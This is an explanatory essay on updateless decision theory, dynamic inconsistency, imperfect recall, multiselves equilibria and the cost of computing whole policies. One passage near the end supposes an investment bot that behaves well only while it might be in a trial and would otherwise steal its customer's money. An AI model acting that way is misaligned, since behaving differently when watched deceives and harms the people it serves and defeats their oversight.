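# Why bounded agents cannot optimise a whole policy at once, and how they coordinate with their own future choices

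## What does it mean to choose a whole policy, and why would an agent want to?

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation an agent might face. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, mostly starts from single choices: the agent lists its options, weighs the possible results of each by their probability, and takes the option with the best average result. An agent that makes many choices over time can do this in each situation as it arises, or it can compare whole policies before anything has happened and then follow the best one. Often both methods lead to the same behaviour. When they don't, the agent that chose a whole policy does better on average, as judged from the start. But the number of policies grows so fast with the number of situations that a bounded agent, one with limited time, memory and computation, cannot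 compare them all. Game theorists, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have each worked on what such an agent should do instead.

### Trees, histories and policies

The standard picture of a problem with several choices is a decision tree. It starts at a single point, the root, and branches wherever events can go more than one way. The agent chooses the branch at some of these points, and at the others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends at a leaf, which has a utility, a number that measures how good that ending is for the agent. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) adds information sets, which are groups of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart, so that it must follow the same rule at every point in a group.

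The observations an agent has received so far make up its history, and the history identifies the situation it is in. A policy π assigns an action π(h) to every history h. (Game theorists usually say "strategy".) The expected utility of a policy is

EU(π) = Σ P(z | π) · u(z)

where z runs over the leaves, u(z) is the utility at leaf z, and P(z | π) is the probability of ending there when the agent follows π. To get that probability, one multiplies the probabilities of all the branches on the path from the root to z. The policy with the highest EU is the ex-ante optimal policy: the best one as judged before any observation arrives.

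A small example shows how this works. A traveller buys a ticket today and learns tomorrow whether the weather is fair or stormy, each with probability one half. With a fixed ticket, travelling is worth 100 in fair weather and −40 in a storm, and staying at home is worth −50, because the fare is lost. A flexible ticket costs 20 more, so travelling is worth 80 or −60, but the seller refunds it in full, so staying at home is worth 0. A policy names a ticket, an action for fair weather and an action for a storm, which makes eight policies. Their expected utilities are:

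| Plan for tomorrow | Flexible ticket | Fixed ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Travel in any weather | 10 | 30 |
| Travel if fair, stay if stormy | 40 | 25 |
| Stay if fair, travel if stormy | −30 | −45 |
| Stay in any weather | 0 | −50 |

The best policy is to buy the flexible ticket and travel only if the weather is fair. Huntley (2011), in *Sequential Decision Making For Choice Functions On Gambles*, calls this kind of listing a "normal form" solution, which turns a sequence of decisions into one choice between gambles.

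### Why choosing step by step usually gives the same answer

The traveller could have reached the same answer without the table by backward induction, solving the last decisions first. With a flexible ticket, the best action is to travel if it is fair (80 against 0) and stay if it is stormy (0 against −60), so that ticket is worth 40 on average. With a fixed ticket, it is best to travel in any weather, since even in a storm travelling gives −40 and staying gives −50. That ticket is worth 30 on average, so the traveller chooses the flexible one today.

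The agreement is no accident of the numbers. For any ticket, the expected utility of a policy is

½ · u(ticket, action if fair) + ½ · u(ticket, action if stormy)

The fair-weather action appears in only one term, and the weight on that term does not depend on the action chosen. So the traveller can maximise the sum by maximising each term separately. If the traveller sees sunshine tomorrow, the storm term drops out and the weight on the fair-weather term rises from one half to one, but neither change affects which fair-weather action is best. In a longer tree, the same argument applies at each step from the leaves back to the root. Huntley calls the resulting property subtree perfectness, meaning that the solution of the whole problem, restricted to a part of the tree, is also the solution of that part taken alone.

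### What breaks the agreement

Nothing in the example reacted to the traveller's plans. If someone can predict the agent and acts on the prediction, the action a policy prescribes in one history can change the probability of reaching that history, or the payoff in a different one. A later action then affects more than one term of the sum, so the terms can no longer be optimised separately. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes how an agent that conditions on what it sees can, as a result, reject a choice that is bad in the moment but part of the best policy.

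The traveller also remembered which ticket was in the drawer. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) defines perfect recall as the condition that all the histories in one information set contain the same sequence of the player's own earlier moves and information. An agent with imperfect recall lacks this. One of the games that Tewolde and colleagues use has an information set that the agent can enter twice without knowing which visit it is on, and the expected utility is

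5 · p(L) · p(R) · p(X) + p(R) · p(Y)

where L and R are actions at that set, and X and Y are the two actions at another. To earn the 5, the agent must play L on one visit and R on the other. No deterministic policy can do that, so none earns more than 1, while tossing a fair coin between L and R and then playing X earns 1.25. Here the probabilities multiply each other, so the agent cannot tune one visit while leaving the other alone. Forgetting does damage even when no information set comes up twice on a path. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) contains a game in which a policy worth 2 passes the test of taking a best action at every information set, given suitable beliefs, although the best policy is worth almost 2.5.

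Preferences can also shift over time. The article on updateless decision theory at LessWrong, an online forum where much of this theory was developed, gives the example of hyperbolic discounting, a common model of human impatience in which a reward's value is divided by its delay. A person who discounts this way values 100 dollars in one week and 200 dollars in two weeks equally. A year before the 100 dollars is due, they compare 100/52 with 200/53, find the larger sum nearly twice as good, and plan to wait for it. But a few days before the 100 dollars is due, they prefer the 100. Exponential discounting, under which each week of delay cuts the value by the same factor, never produces this reversal.

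Limited computation causes a different sort of failure. An agent that cannot work through its whole decision tree has to stop somewhere and guess what the rest is worth. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) models this with truncated decision trees, in which the agent gives a subjective evaluation to each continuation it leaves unanalysed. A later self, closer to the point where the analysis stopped, can look further ahead and may reject the plan even if its tastes have not changed and no predictor is involved. The early plan may just be a mistake here, whereas in the predictor cases there is a good argument for sticking with it.

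### Parfit's Hitchhiker and Counterfactual Mugging

Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is the easier of the two standard cases with a predictor. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at predicting people stops, and will take the agent to town only if she predicts that it will pay her 10,000 dollars on arrival. Once in town, the agent is safe whether or not it pays, so if it chooses at that moment, it keeps the money. But the driver would have left behind an agent that chooses this way. The policy of paying is therefore better than the policy of refusing, because it saves the agent's life at a cost of 10,000 dollars.

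This works even if the driver sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose survival is worth 1,000,000 dollars and death 0, and she predicts correctly with probability p whatever the policy. A policy of paying then yields p · 990,000 dollars on average, and a policy of refusing yields (1 − p) · 1,000,000. Paying has the higher average once p exceeds about 0.503, so her predictions only need to be slightly better than a coin toss.

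Counterfactual Mugging (Nesov, 2009) is harder to accept. In a version with smaller sums, a predictor called Omega, which is known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent 100 dollars, provided that the agent would have handed over the 10 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains all this and asks for the money.

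Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth ½ · (−10) + ½ · 100 = 45 dollars, and the policy of refusing is worth 0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs 10 dollars and brings in nothing, now or later. Nesov's own figures were 100 and 10,000 dollars, for an expected gain of 4,950, and he granted that paying "seems absurd" at that point. He also specified that the agent learns of the game only after the toss, so it can't make the choice easy by signing a contract beforehand with a third party to forfeit 1,000 dollars if it refuses Omega. As with the driver, Omega's predictions need not be perfect. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, paying is the better policy whenever q is above 0.55.

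The two cases differ in who gets the benefit. The hitchhiker who pays is alive because they are someone who pays. The agent who gives Omega 100 dollars gets nothing in the world where it pays, and the benefit goes to the self that would have existed had the coin landed the other way. LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* entry calls cases like the mugging "mixed-upside" and cases like the hitchhiker "all-upside". Someone could reasonably accept policy choice for the hitchhiker but not for the mugging.

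The best policy can also be to refuse to pay. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a blackmailer who can predict a wealthy trading program and has a computer virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least 150 million dollars unless the program pays him 100 million. He releases the virus only if he is confident of payment. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, but if the program's policy is to refuse, he predicts this and does not release it.

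In all these cases the agent is dynamically inconsistent. LessWrong defines this as a case where an agent, given the chance to commit to a decision early, sometimes strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. The agent can be treated as two decision-makers, an early self who wants the later self to pay Omega and a later self who keeps the money. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) describes the conflict in terms of plans. A plan is rationally choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a menu of all possible plans, and rationally implementable if the agent could rationally take each step when its time comes. Dynamic consistency requires the two to coincide. Paying Omega is choosable for the early self but, on the usual theories, not implementable for the later one.

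When the two selves start to disagree depends on the agent's decision theory. An agent using causal decision theory picks the act that causes the best outcome, while one using evidential decision theory picks the act that would be the best news about the outcome. According to LessWrong's analysis, a causal agent would commit to paying Omega only if asked before Omega takes the scan it uses for its prediction, because nothing the agent does after that can affect the prediction. An evidential agent would still commit after the scan, as long as it has not seen the coin, but both refuse once they know it landed tails.

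### Updateless decision theory

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a way of choosing under which the later self would pay without a contract. The post appeared on LessWrong that August and did not yet use the name updateless decision theory (UDT) (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of decision theory*). Dai imagines the agent as a program that receives an input, consisting of everything it remembers and perceives, and must return an output. The world is another program, which runs the agent's program as a part of itself. The agent considers how the world program would run for each output its own program might return on that input, and returns the output with the best expected result. It does not discard the possible worlds that its input has ruled out.

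McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this out as a formula. With h for the input, a for an output and E for a complete course of events, the agent at h computes for every action

EU_h(a) = Σ M(h, a, E) · U(E)

and takes the action with the highest value. The sum runs over all courses of events, U(E) is the utility of E, and M(h, a, E) is the probability that events take the course E if the agent's program returns a on input h. Dai called M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and left open how to build it, because a real agent is uncertain about the results of computations as well as about facts. This version is UDT 1.0.

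In the mugging, h is "the coin landed tails". If the agent pays, M assigns probability one half to tails, where it loses 10 dollars, and one half to heads, where it receives 100, so the sum is 45. An agent that updated on tails would first rule out heads, so its sum for paying would be −10. Dai's post uses Nesov's larger amounts, with the coin reversed, in a short program where the agent starts with 100 dollars. If the agent gives the money away, it ends with 0 on one side of the coin and 10,100 on the other, an average of 5,050. If it refuses, it ends with 100 either way. The difference of 4,950 is the expected gain from paying in Nesov's version.

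Despite the name, an "updateless" agent still responds to evidence, as one of Dai's examples shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the agent must give the probability that the next ball will be red. The best rule for mapping inputs to outputs is to answer with the share of red balls among those remaining, as a Bayesian would after updating. Observations determine what the agent does because they are the input to the rule, but the agent doesn't use them to decide which rule is best.

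In February 2010 Dai revised the theory, because copies of an agent that each choose their own output separately can fail to coordinate with one another. The revised version, UDT 1.1, evaluates whole policies:

EU(π) = Σ M(π, E) · U(E)

Here M(π, E) is the probability of the course of events E if the agent's program implements the policy π. The agent finds the policy π* with the highest value without using its input, and then takes the action π*(h) at history h. As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers π* never needs to calculate an expected utility again. In Counterfactual Mugging there is only one decision to make, so UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 give the same answer.

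David Gauthier argued for choosing policies in 1994, before Dai did. Soares and Fallenstein cite him and credit Christopher Meacham with a similar procedure in 2010. An agent can choose policies without accepting Dai's account of what a choice brings about. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) classifies theories by whether the agent updates before choosing and, separately, by whether it reasons causally, evidentially or about the output of its own decision function, so a causal decision theorist can also be updateless.

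Soares and Fallenstein argue for policy choice on the grounds that an agent that selects policies can always select "condition on everything I observe, then do what looks best", so it loses nothing when that policy is best, while an agent that always conditions on its observations cannot in general imitate the best policy. The argument is sound, but it relies on measuring success by expected utility at the start, and critics dispute that measure.

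### The later self's objection

Many philosophers think the later self is right, because it knows which branch is real. The heads branch of Omega's game did not happen, the driver has already driven, and paying is just a loss. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues for this view with a puzzle. An agent sees two transparent boxes. One holds 1,000 dollars, and the other usually holds a million if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. Taking both boxes is guaranteed to bring 1,000 dollars more than taking one, so Schwarz considers it the rational choice, even though nearly everyone who takes one box leaves a millionaire and most of those who take both leave with 1,000 dollars. On this view, the predictor rewards a disposition to choose irrationally. An agent may well profit from having that disposition, but acting on it is still irrational.

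Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, answer that such a predictor responds only to what the agent will decide, which is up to the agent, and not to how it decides, so she is not rewarding irrationality as such. The updateless reply to the point about the real branch is that Omega's prediction and the agent's choice result from the same reasoning, so when the agent settles what to do on tails, it also settles what Omega predicted on heads. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) advises the agent to think of itself as all of its copies at once, and Soares and Fallenstein describe an updateless agent as acting as if it could not tell whether it is facing the real situation or is only part of somebody's prediction. These replies will not persuade a critic who holds that an agent should care only about the branch it is in. The two sides agree on the calculations but disagree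 about whether a choice should be judged by the beliefs the agent had at the start or by those it has now.

Even someone who sides with the early self has to get the early beliefs right. Readers of Nesov's post soon proposed a second predictor, which pays only people who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent expects to meet this predictor with probability p and the ordinary Omega otherwise, and that both pay out 100 dollars. The expected value in dollars is then 45 · (1 − p) for a policy of giving Omega the 10 dollars and 100 · p for a policy of refusing. Paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 0.31. An updateless agent has to take p from its prior, even if little thought went into that prior.

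## Why can good separate choices add up to a bad policy?

Even with a sound prior, an updateless agent can do badly if it works out its actions one at a time. We can model the agent as a team with one player for each situation it might face. Each player sees only what the agent would see in that situation and chooses only the action to take there. All the players receive the same payoff, the agent's utility, but they can still fail because the right action for one player often depends on what the others do, which that player doesn't control.

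### Two copies that must differ

In the example that led Dai to UDT 1.1, Omega copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and picks option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets 10 dollars if their choices differ and nothing if they match. A person would probably think of "1 takes A, 2 takes B" easily, but Dai wanted to know whether UDT 1.0 would reach that solution by following its own rules.

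To evaluate returning A, a UDT 1.0 agent that receives the input 1 needs some view of what the copy that receives 2 would then return. If it expects the other copy to return A too, then by symmetry it expects that returning B would mean the other copy returns B, so both options look worthless. If it expects the other copy to do the opposite of whatever it does, A and B both look worth 10 dollars, and it has to break the tie, say by choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. But the other copy reasons the same way, so both return A and get nothing.

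A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four possible policies before considering its input. Two of them give both copies the same option and earn nothing, and the other two earn 10 dollars per copy. The two better policies still tie, but because both copies compare the same list of policies, any fixed tie-breaking convention will make them choose the same one, such as "A on 1, B on 2". Each copy then looks up the action for its own input.

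The trouble can arise even without a tie. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two copies which of two buttons to press, and pays each copy 500 dollars if both obey, 100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is better whatever the other copy does. But some versions of UDT 1.0 use proofs instead of probabilities, and search for a theorem of the form "if the program returns this action on this input, the utility is U". Such a theorem has no easy proof here, because the payoff also depends on what the program returns on the other input. A theorem about the whole policy "obey every instruction" is easy to prove, and an agent that searches for theorems about policies will find it.

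### Can the right beliefs about oneself repair this?

McAllister's formal statement of UDT 1.0 puts few limits on the mathematical intuition M, mainly that it give a proper probability distribution for each input and output. He replied to Dai that a UDT 1.0 agent with a suitable M wins the game. One such M makes these predictions:

| Input | Output considered | Predicted output of the other copy | Predicted payoff per copy |
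|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 10 |
| 1 | B | B | 0 |
| 2 | A | A | 0 |
| 2 | B | A | 10 |

An agent with this M returns A on 1 and B on 2, and its predictions come true.

Nesov objected that this was cheating, because by choosing M to suit the case, one can "prove" that some UDT agent makes the right choice in any problem, and also that some UDT agent makes the worst one. McAllister answered by naming conditions on M that don't mention the right answer. M must predict what will happen, correctly and with certainty. It must also correctly predict what would happen if someone changed the program's output on one input and left the other output alone. He went through the cases and found that every M that meets these conditions wins Dai's game. The last condition matters most, since it rules out the belief that the other copy will always do the opposite.

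This shows that UDT 1.0 is compatible with winning, but not how an agent would come to have such an M. Nesov pointed out that M is supposed to be a general algorithm for estimating the consequences of outputs, so we can't choose its values separately for each problem. That algorithm can't infer with certainty from the problem that copy 2 will return B. Nesov thought it should be uncertain, perhaps leaning slightly towards one answer, which would be enough to settle the choice. McAllister's conditions also allow two arrangements, and the copies need to share the same one. He wasn't optimistic that his approach would work in general, and a change to the payoffs is enough to make it fail.

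### Ten dollars or twenty

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a coordination problem in which one answer is plainly better. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of 10 or 20 dollars. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two choices differ. The agent's payoff in dollars is:

| | Counterpart picks 10 | Counterpart picks 20 |
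|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks 10** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent picks 20** | 0 | 20 |

Suppose the agent decides only for the side of the coin it sees, and gives probability q to its counterpart picking 20, whatever it picks itself. Picking 20 is then worth 20q dollars on average and picking 10 is worth 10(1 − q), so it picks 20 only if q is above 1/3. An agent that starts with q = 1/4 expects 5 dollars from picking 20 and 7.50 from picking 10, so it picks 10. Its counterpart runs the same program with the same prior, so it also picks 10. Each thought the other would probably pick 10 and was right, so playing again would give neither a reason to change.

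A UDT 1.0 agent need not treat the two choices as independent. Let r be the probability that the counterpart picks 20 if the agent does, and s the probability that it picks 10 if the agent does. The agent picks 20 when 20r is greater than 10s. If it is sure of a match either way, r and s are both 1 and it picks 20. If r is 0.4 and s is 0.9, it picks 10. According to LessWrong, the result depends on the prior, whereas a UDT 1.1 agent always picks 20. Believing that its counterpart will do the same makes this case easy for an agent but makes Dai's game hopeless, so an agent can't rely on one general assumption about how its choices are related.

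McAllister's conditions don't help here either. An M that is certain the counterpart will pick 10 is correct if both pick 10, and it stays correct if someone changes one of the two choices. This M meets all the conditions, yet the agent gets 10 dollars instead of 20. In Dai's game, every M that met the conditions won, but only because the two stable arrangements happen to be equally good.

### Stable and arbitrarily bad

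Game theorists have a name for an arrangement like the one in which both sides pick 10. A multiselves equilibrium is a policy that the agent cannot improve by changing its choice at one information set while the rest stays fixed. In symbols, π is a multiselves equilibrium if

EU(π) ≥ EU(π with α at I)

for every information set I and every action α available there, including randomised ones. The ex-ante optimal policy always meets this condition, since a change at one information set just produces another policy, and no policy is better than the best. The converse fails. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, show how badly with an agent that chooses twice and has forgotten its first choice by the time it makes the second. The payoffs are:

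| | Second choice: right | Second choice: left |
|---|---|---|
| **First choice: right** | λ | 0 |
| **First choice: left** | 0 | 1 |

If the agent expects to go left at the other point, going left is best at this one, so "left, left" is a multiselves equilibrium. It earns 1, while "right, right" earns λ. Since λ can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit to how much the agent can lose.

Randomising can make things even worse. The 10-or-20 case has another equilibrium, in which the agent picks 20 with probability 1/3 on each side of the coin. Both options then have the same expected payoff, so the agent can't gain by changing its choice on one side alone. The expected payoff is 20 · 1/9 + 10 · 4/9, or about 6.67 dollars, less than the 10 dollars from always picking 10.

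Some problems do put a floor under the loss. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, adapt an argument from the study of selfish behaviour in multi-player games. Suppose there is a reference policy with the following property. Start from any policy π, switch one information set at a time to the reference policy, and average the resulting utilities. That average is always at least a · EU(best) − b · EU(π), for some fixed numbers a and b. At a multiselves equilibrium no single switch raises the utility, so EU(π) is at least as high as the average, and rearranging gives

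EU(π) ≥ a / (1 + b) · EU(best)

In the coin case, with "always pick 20" as the reference policy, a = 1/2 and b = 1 work. Every multiselves equilibrium is therefore worth at least 5 dollars, a quarter of 20, and the worst one is worth slightly more, at 6.67 dollars. For the table with λ, this method can guarantee at most 1/λ of the best payoff.

An agent that needs to be unpredictable may also have to coordinate its random choices across time. Tewolde and colleagues describe a footballer taking a penalty who picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper guesses the wrong side, so she would like to play "left, left" half the time and "right, right" the other half. Without a shared signal, though, she can only randomise separately at each point, and two separate coin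 tosses would give different sides half the time. If each choice must be randomised independently, the game has no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing their own whole strategy).

### The absentminded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced a driver who, unlike the forgetful agents so far, can't tell his first decision from his second. His road has two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one, he doesn't remember whether he has already passed the other. Entering the same information set more than once on a single path is called absentmindedness. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second takes him home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

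Before setting out, the driver can only choose a probability p of continuing, which applies at both exits. The expected payoff is

EU(p) = (1 − p) · 0 + p(1 − p) · 4 + p² · 1 = 4p − 3p²

which peaks at p = 2/3 with a value of 4/3. If he couldn't randomise, his best policy would be to continue every time, for a payoff of 1.

The plan of always continuing is worth 1 to the driver, but when he reaches an exit, he wants to leave. *Paradox of the absentminded driver* reproduces Piccione and Rubinstein's reasoning: under this plan he will pass both exits, so he gives probability 1/2 to being at the first, and leaving now is worth ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2. He wants to change his plan although his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing new, since he always knew he would reach an exit. But if he now concludes that he would have left at any exit he came to, this must be the first one, and he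 should continue after all.

The same conflict appears with p = 2/3. A driver with this policy always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so on arrival he gives probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he thinks he can choose a new p for this exit and any later one. He then expects

3/5 · (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3p)

which is 1.6 at p = 2/3 but rises to 1.8 at p = 1/3. So he switches to 1/3. Judged from the start, though, a policy of 1/3 is worth only 1.

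Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, granted that the driver has different things to consider on the road than at the planning stage, but denied that there is any paradox or inconsistency. On their view, the driver at an exit decides only what to do at that exit, and has to take his behaviour at the other one as given. If he continues with probability q at the other exit, then continuing with probability p at this one is worth

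[(4 − 6q) · p + 4q] / (1 + q)

He should continue for certain when q is below 2/3 and leave for certain when q is above 2/3. When q is exactly 2/3, his choice of p doesn't affect his expected payoff. So 2/3 is the only policy he can expect to follow without wanting to depart from it when he arrives.

This seems the better analysis. The driver who switches to 1/3 counts some of the benefit twice. On a trip that passes the first exit, he counts the new p's effect at the second exit once when he imagines himself at the first and again when he imagines himself at the second. If he treats himself as choosing for both exits, he should evaluate the trip once, with 4p − 3p², and he gets 2/3 again. If he uses the 3/5, he should treat his choice as affecting only one exit. His beliefs about where he is have to be consistent with what he thinks he controls. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that same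 year in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, where they classified the responses and said their aim had been to point out major problems with the usual model of decisions with imperfect recall. Their example did show that the model leaves open what a choice at an information set controls.

*The Forgetful Passenger* contains a similar-looking case that involves no mistake. A passenger may buy a 30-dollar lottery ticket at station X and another at station Y, but he can't tell the stations apart. Half of all trips end after X with no prize. The others go on to Y, and on half of those every ticket he holds wins 100 dollars. A ticket bought at X has a one-in-four chance of winning, so on its own it isn't worth 30 dollars. But the policy of buying at each station earns ½ · (−30) + ¼ · (−60) + ¼ · 140 = 5 dollars on average, because the expected gain from buying at Y is larger than the expected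 loss from buying at X.

Multiselves equilibrium has two versions, which differ in what the driver is assumed to control. The definition above is the evidential version, in which a change at an information set applies on every visit. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if he deviates now, he presumably deviates every time. A causal decision theorist treats the deviation as a single event. Tewolde and colleagues use a longer drive in which the driver earns 6 only if he continues twice and then leaves. A causal driver whose policy is to leave at once sees no gain from continuing once, since he would leave at the next exit anyway, so he keeps his policy and earns 0. An evidential driver sees that continuing half the time would earn 6/8. Every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one, but not the other way round, and without absentmindedness the two are the same.

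### When separate choices are enough

Separate choices are safe if the payoff splits into one term per choice, as the traveller's did once the ticket was bought. They are almost as safe for an agent that has perfect recall and whose surroundings don't react to its policy, because it can work backwards from the last decision.

Even an agent with perfect recall has to work backwards, because a multiselves equilibrium can still be bad. In an example by Berker and colleagues, playing L twice earns 1 and playing R followed by L earns a tiny amount ε. Suppose an agent plans to play R and then L, but would play R second if it had opened with L. Switching only its first move to L would earn nothing, because it would then play R. Changing only what it would do after L wouldn't help either, because it never opens with L. The plan is therefore an equilibrium, even though it earns only ε. Better memory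 makes this worse equilibrium possible, because an agent that can't remember its first move has only one rule for the second, and "always L" is then the only equilibrium.

One way to rule out such plans is to assume that the agent might sometimes choose an action by mistake. Berker and colleagues consider nearby policies that give every action some positive probability, and divide the gain from a change at an information set by the probability of reaching it, so that rare situations count in full. In a single-player game with perfect recall, only optimal policies pass this stricter test. This is not guaranteed with partial memory, and they give an example in which remembering slightly more adds a worse equilibrium that still passes.

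Economists have studied the same question for actual teams, whose members share a goal but know different things. In team theory, a set of decision rules is person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the team's expected payoff by changing their own rule alone. This is the same condition as a multiselves equilibrium. Roy Radner proved in 1962 that such a set of rules is the best overall if no member's action affects what another member observes, the payoff in every state of the world is a smooth, concave function of all the actions together, and some technical conditions hold. A concave function never rises above its tangents, so it has no separate peaks.

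The proof assumes that no member can gain by changing alone, so the slope of the expected payoff in each member's own direction is zero or negative. For a smooth function, the slope in any joint direction is the sum of the slopes in the separate directions, so no joint direction has a positive slope either. A concave function is at its maximum wherever no direction has a positive slope.

Both smoothness and concavity matter. Suppose two members choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1, with a payoff of x + y − 3|x − y|. This payoff is concave but not smooth, because it has a sharp ridge along x = y. At (0, 0), a member who moves up alone loses more from the mismatch than they gain, so the team is stuck at 0, although it could earn 2 at (1, 1). The 10-or-20 case is smooth but not concave. If the agent picks 20 with the same probability x on both sides of the coin, its expected payoff is 30x²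 − 20x + 10. This falls from 10 at x = 0 to 6.67 at the randomised equilibrium, x = 1/3, then rises to 20 at x = 1.

The condition on what members observe is also essential. Hans Witsenhausen showed this in 1968 with a team of two, in which the first member's action changes what the second one sees. The costs are quadratic and the noise is normally distributed, which would usually make linear rules optimal. The best pair of linear rules is person-by-person optimal, but for some parameter values a pair with a nonlinear rule does better. An agent is in the same position if its early actions determine what its later self will learn but it can't pass on everything it knew.

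### What memory is worth

If the driver could remember passing an exit, he would always get home and earn 4 instead of 4/3. Berker and colleagues call the ratio of these two numbers, here 3, the value of recall. They calculate it by splitting each information set just enough for the agent to remember everything it once knew and did, so that the ratio doesn't include gains from new information. In one of their games, the best policy earns 2/3 without memory, 3/2 with it, and 2 if the agent also learns the outcome of a chance event it never observed. The value of recall in that game is 9/4, and the further rise from 3/2 to 2 comes from new information.

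Memory never hurts a single agent that always follows its best policy, because the agent can ignore what it remembers. Berker and colleagues prove that memory helps such an agent only if the game contains absentmindedness or chance events, and they bound the gain from each.

For absentmindedness, the bound depends on how hard it is to reach the best ending when the agent must use the same probabilities on every visit. Suppose the path to an ending z enters an information set n times and takes action a on k of those visits. The best probability of a for reaching z is k/n, which contributes a factor of (k/n)^k. Multiplying these factors gives a coefficient α(z), and without chance events the value of recall is at most 1/α for the best ending. The driver has to continue once and leave once, so α is ½ · ½ and the bound is 4, while the true value of recall is 3. The bound can be exact. For example,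 suppose an agent whose memory is wiped after each round must play L in the first half of n rounds and R in the second half, and any mistake earns 0. With memory the agent would always succeed, but without it the best option is to toss a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ.

For chance events, the bound is a measure of how much the chance moves branch. For a single event, this is the number of outcomes. Suppose one of n equally likely outcomes occurs and the agent has to name it twice, but forgets it after the first time. It earns 1 with memory and 1/n without, so memory multiplies its payoff by n. When a game has both absentmindedness and chance events, the bound is the product of the two separate bounds.

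The table with λ has neither, so its value of recall is exactly 1. An agent that chose its whole policy at the start would go right twice and lose nothing by forgetting, so all of the loss, from λ down to 1, comes from making the two choices separately.

When other players are involved, memory can harm everyone. Berker and colleagues imagine an investment bot that first gives its customer, Alice, a free trial and then handles her money. If the bot can't tell whether it is in the trial, it behaves well both times, because trying to steal would probably get it caught during the trial. Alice can therefore trust it. A bot with perfect recall would behave well in the trial and then steal her money. Alice expects this and refuses to use it, so both end up with less.

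## How hard is it to compute the best policy?

An agent that chooses its whole policy at the start avoids the failures of separate choices, but first it has to find the best policy. The obvious way is to list every policy, calculate its expected utility and keep the best. Suppose the agent acts n times, and before each action except the first it makes one of two possible observations. It then has one decision point at the first step, two at the second, four at the third and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1 in all. If it has two actions at each point, there are 2^(2ⁿ − 1) deterministic policies:

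| Steps | Decision points | Deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 6 | 63 | about 9.2 × 10^18 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 |

Each extra step squares the number of policies and then doubles it. A computer that checks a billion policies per second needs about two seconds to check them all for five steps and about 292 years for six. Even storing a single policy soon becomes a problem, because at one bit per decision point, a policy for 40 steps needs about 137 gigabytes.

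### An environment that rewards only one policy

No method can skip most of the list in every environment. If a predictor knows the agent's whole policy, what happens to the agent can depend on all of it. So for any policy π there is a possible environment in which the agent earns 1 if its policy is exactly π and 0 otherwise, even if the only difference is in a situation that never comes up. Suppose the agent can only test policies and see what they earn. A failed test then rules out only the policy tested. With three steps, and every policy equally likely to be the rewarded one, the agent needs 64.5 tests on average. Whatever order it tests them in, the rewarded policy could be the last one.

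This argument is correct, but it covers environments that no agent could know in detail. Specifying an arbitrary environment that reacts to policies requires the probabilities of the next observation for every combination of a history and a policy. With two possible observations, that takes 896 numbers for three steps and about 9 × 10^310 for ten. A bounded agent could not store the ten-step description, even as part of its prior. Any environment that a bounded agent can represent has a much shorter description, so it has regularities that a search may be able to exploit. It is more useful to ask how the work of finding the best policy grows with the length of the environment's description.

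### Four classes of problems

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory they need as the input gets longer. It mostly deals with yes-or-no questions, so the usual question about policies is whether any policy has an expected utility of at least some threshold t. An agent that could answer this quickly for every t could find the best achievable utility by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

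P contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, which takes a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z" and asks whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. A proposed setting is easy to check, but finding one may be hard. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP is like NP, except that the proofs may be exponentially long and checking them may take exponential time.

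Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for that class.

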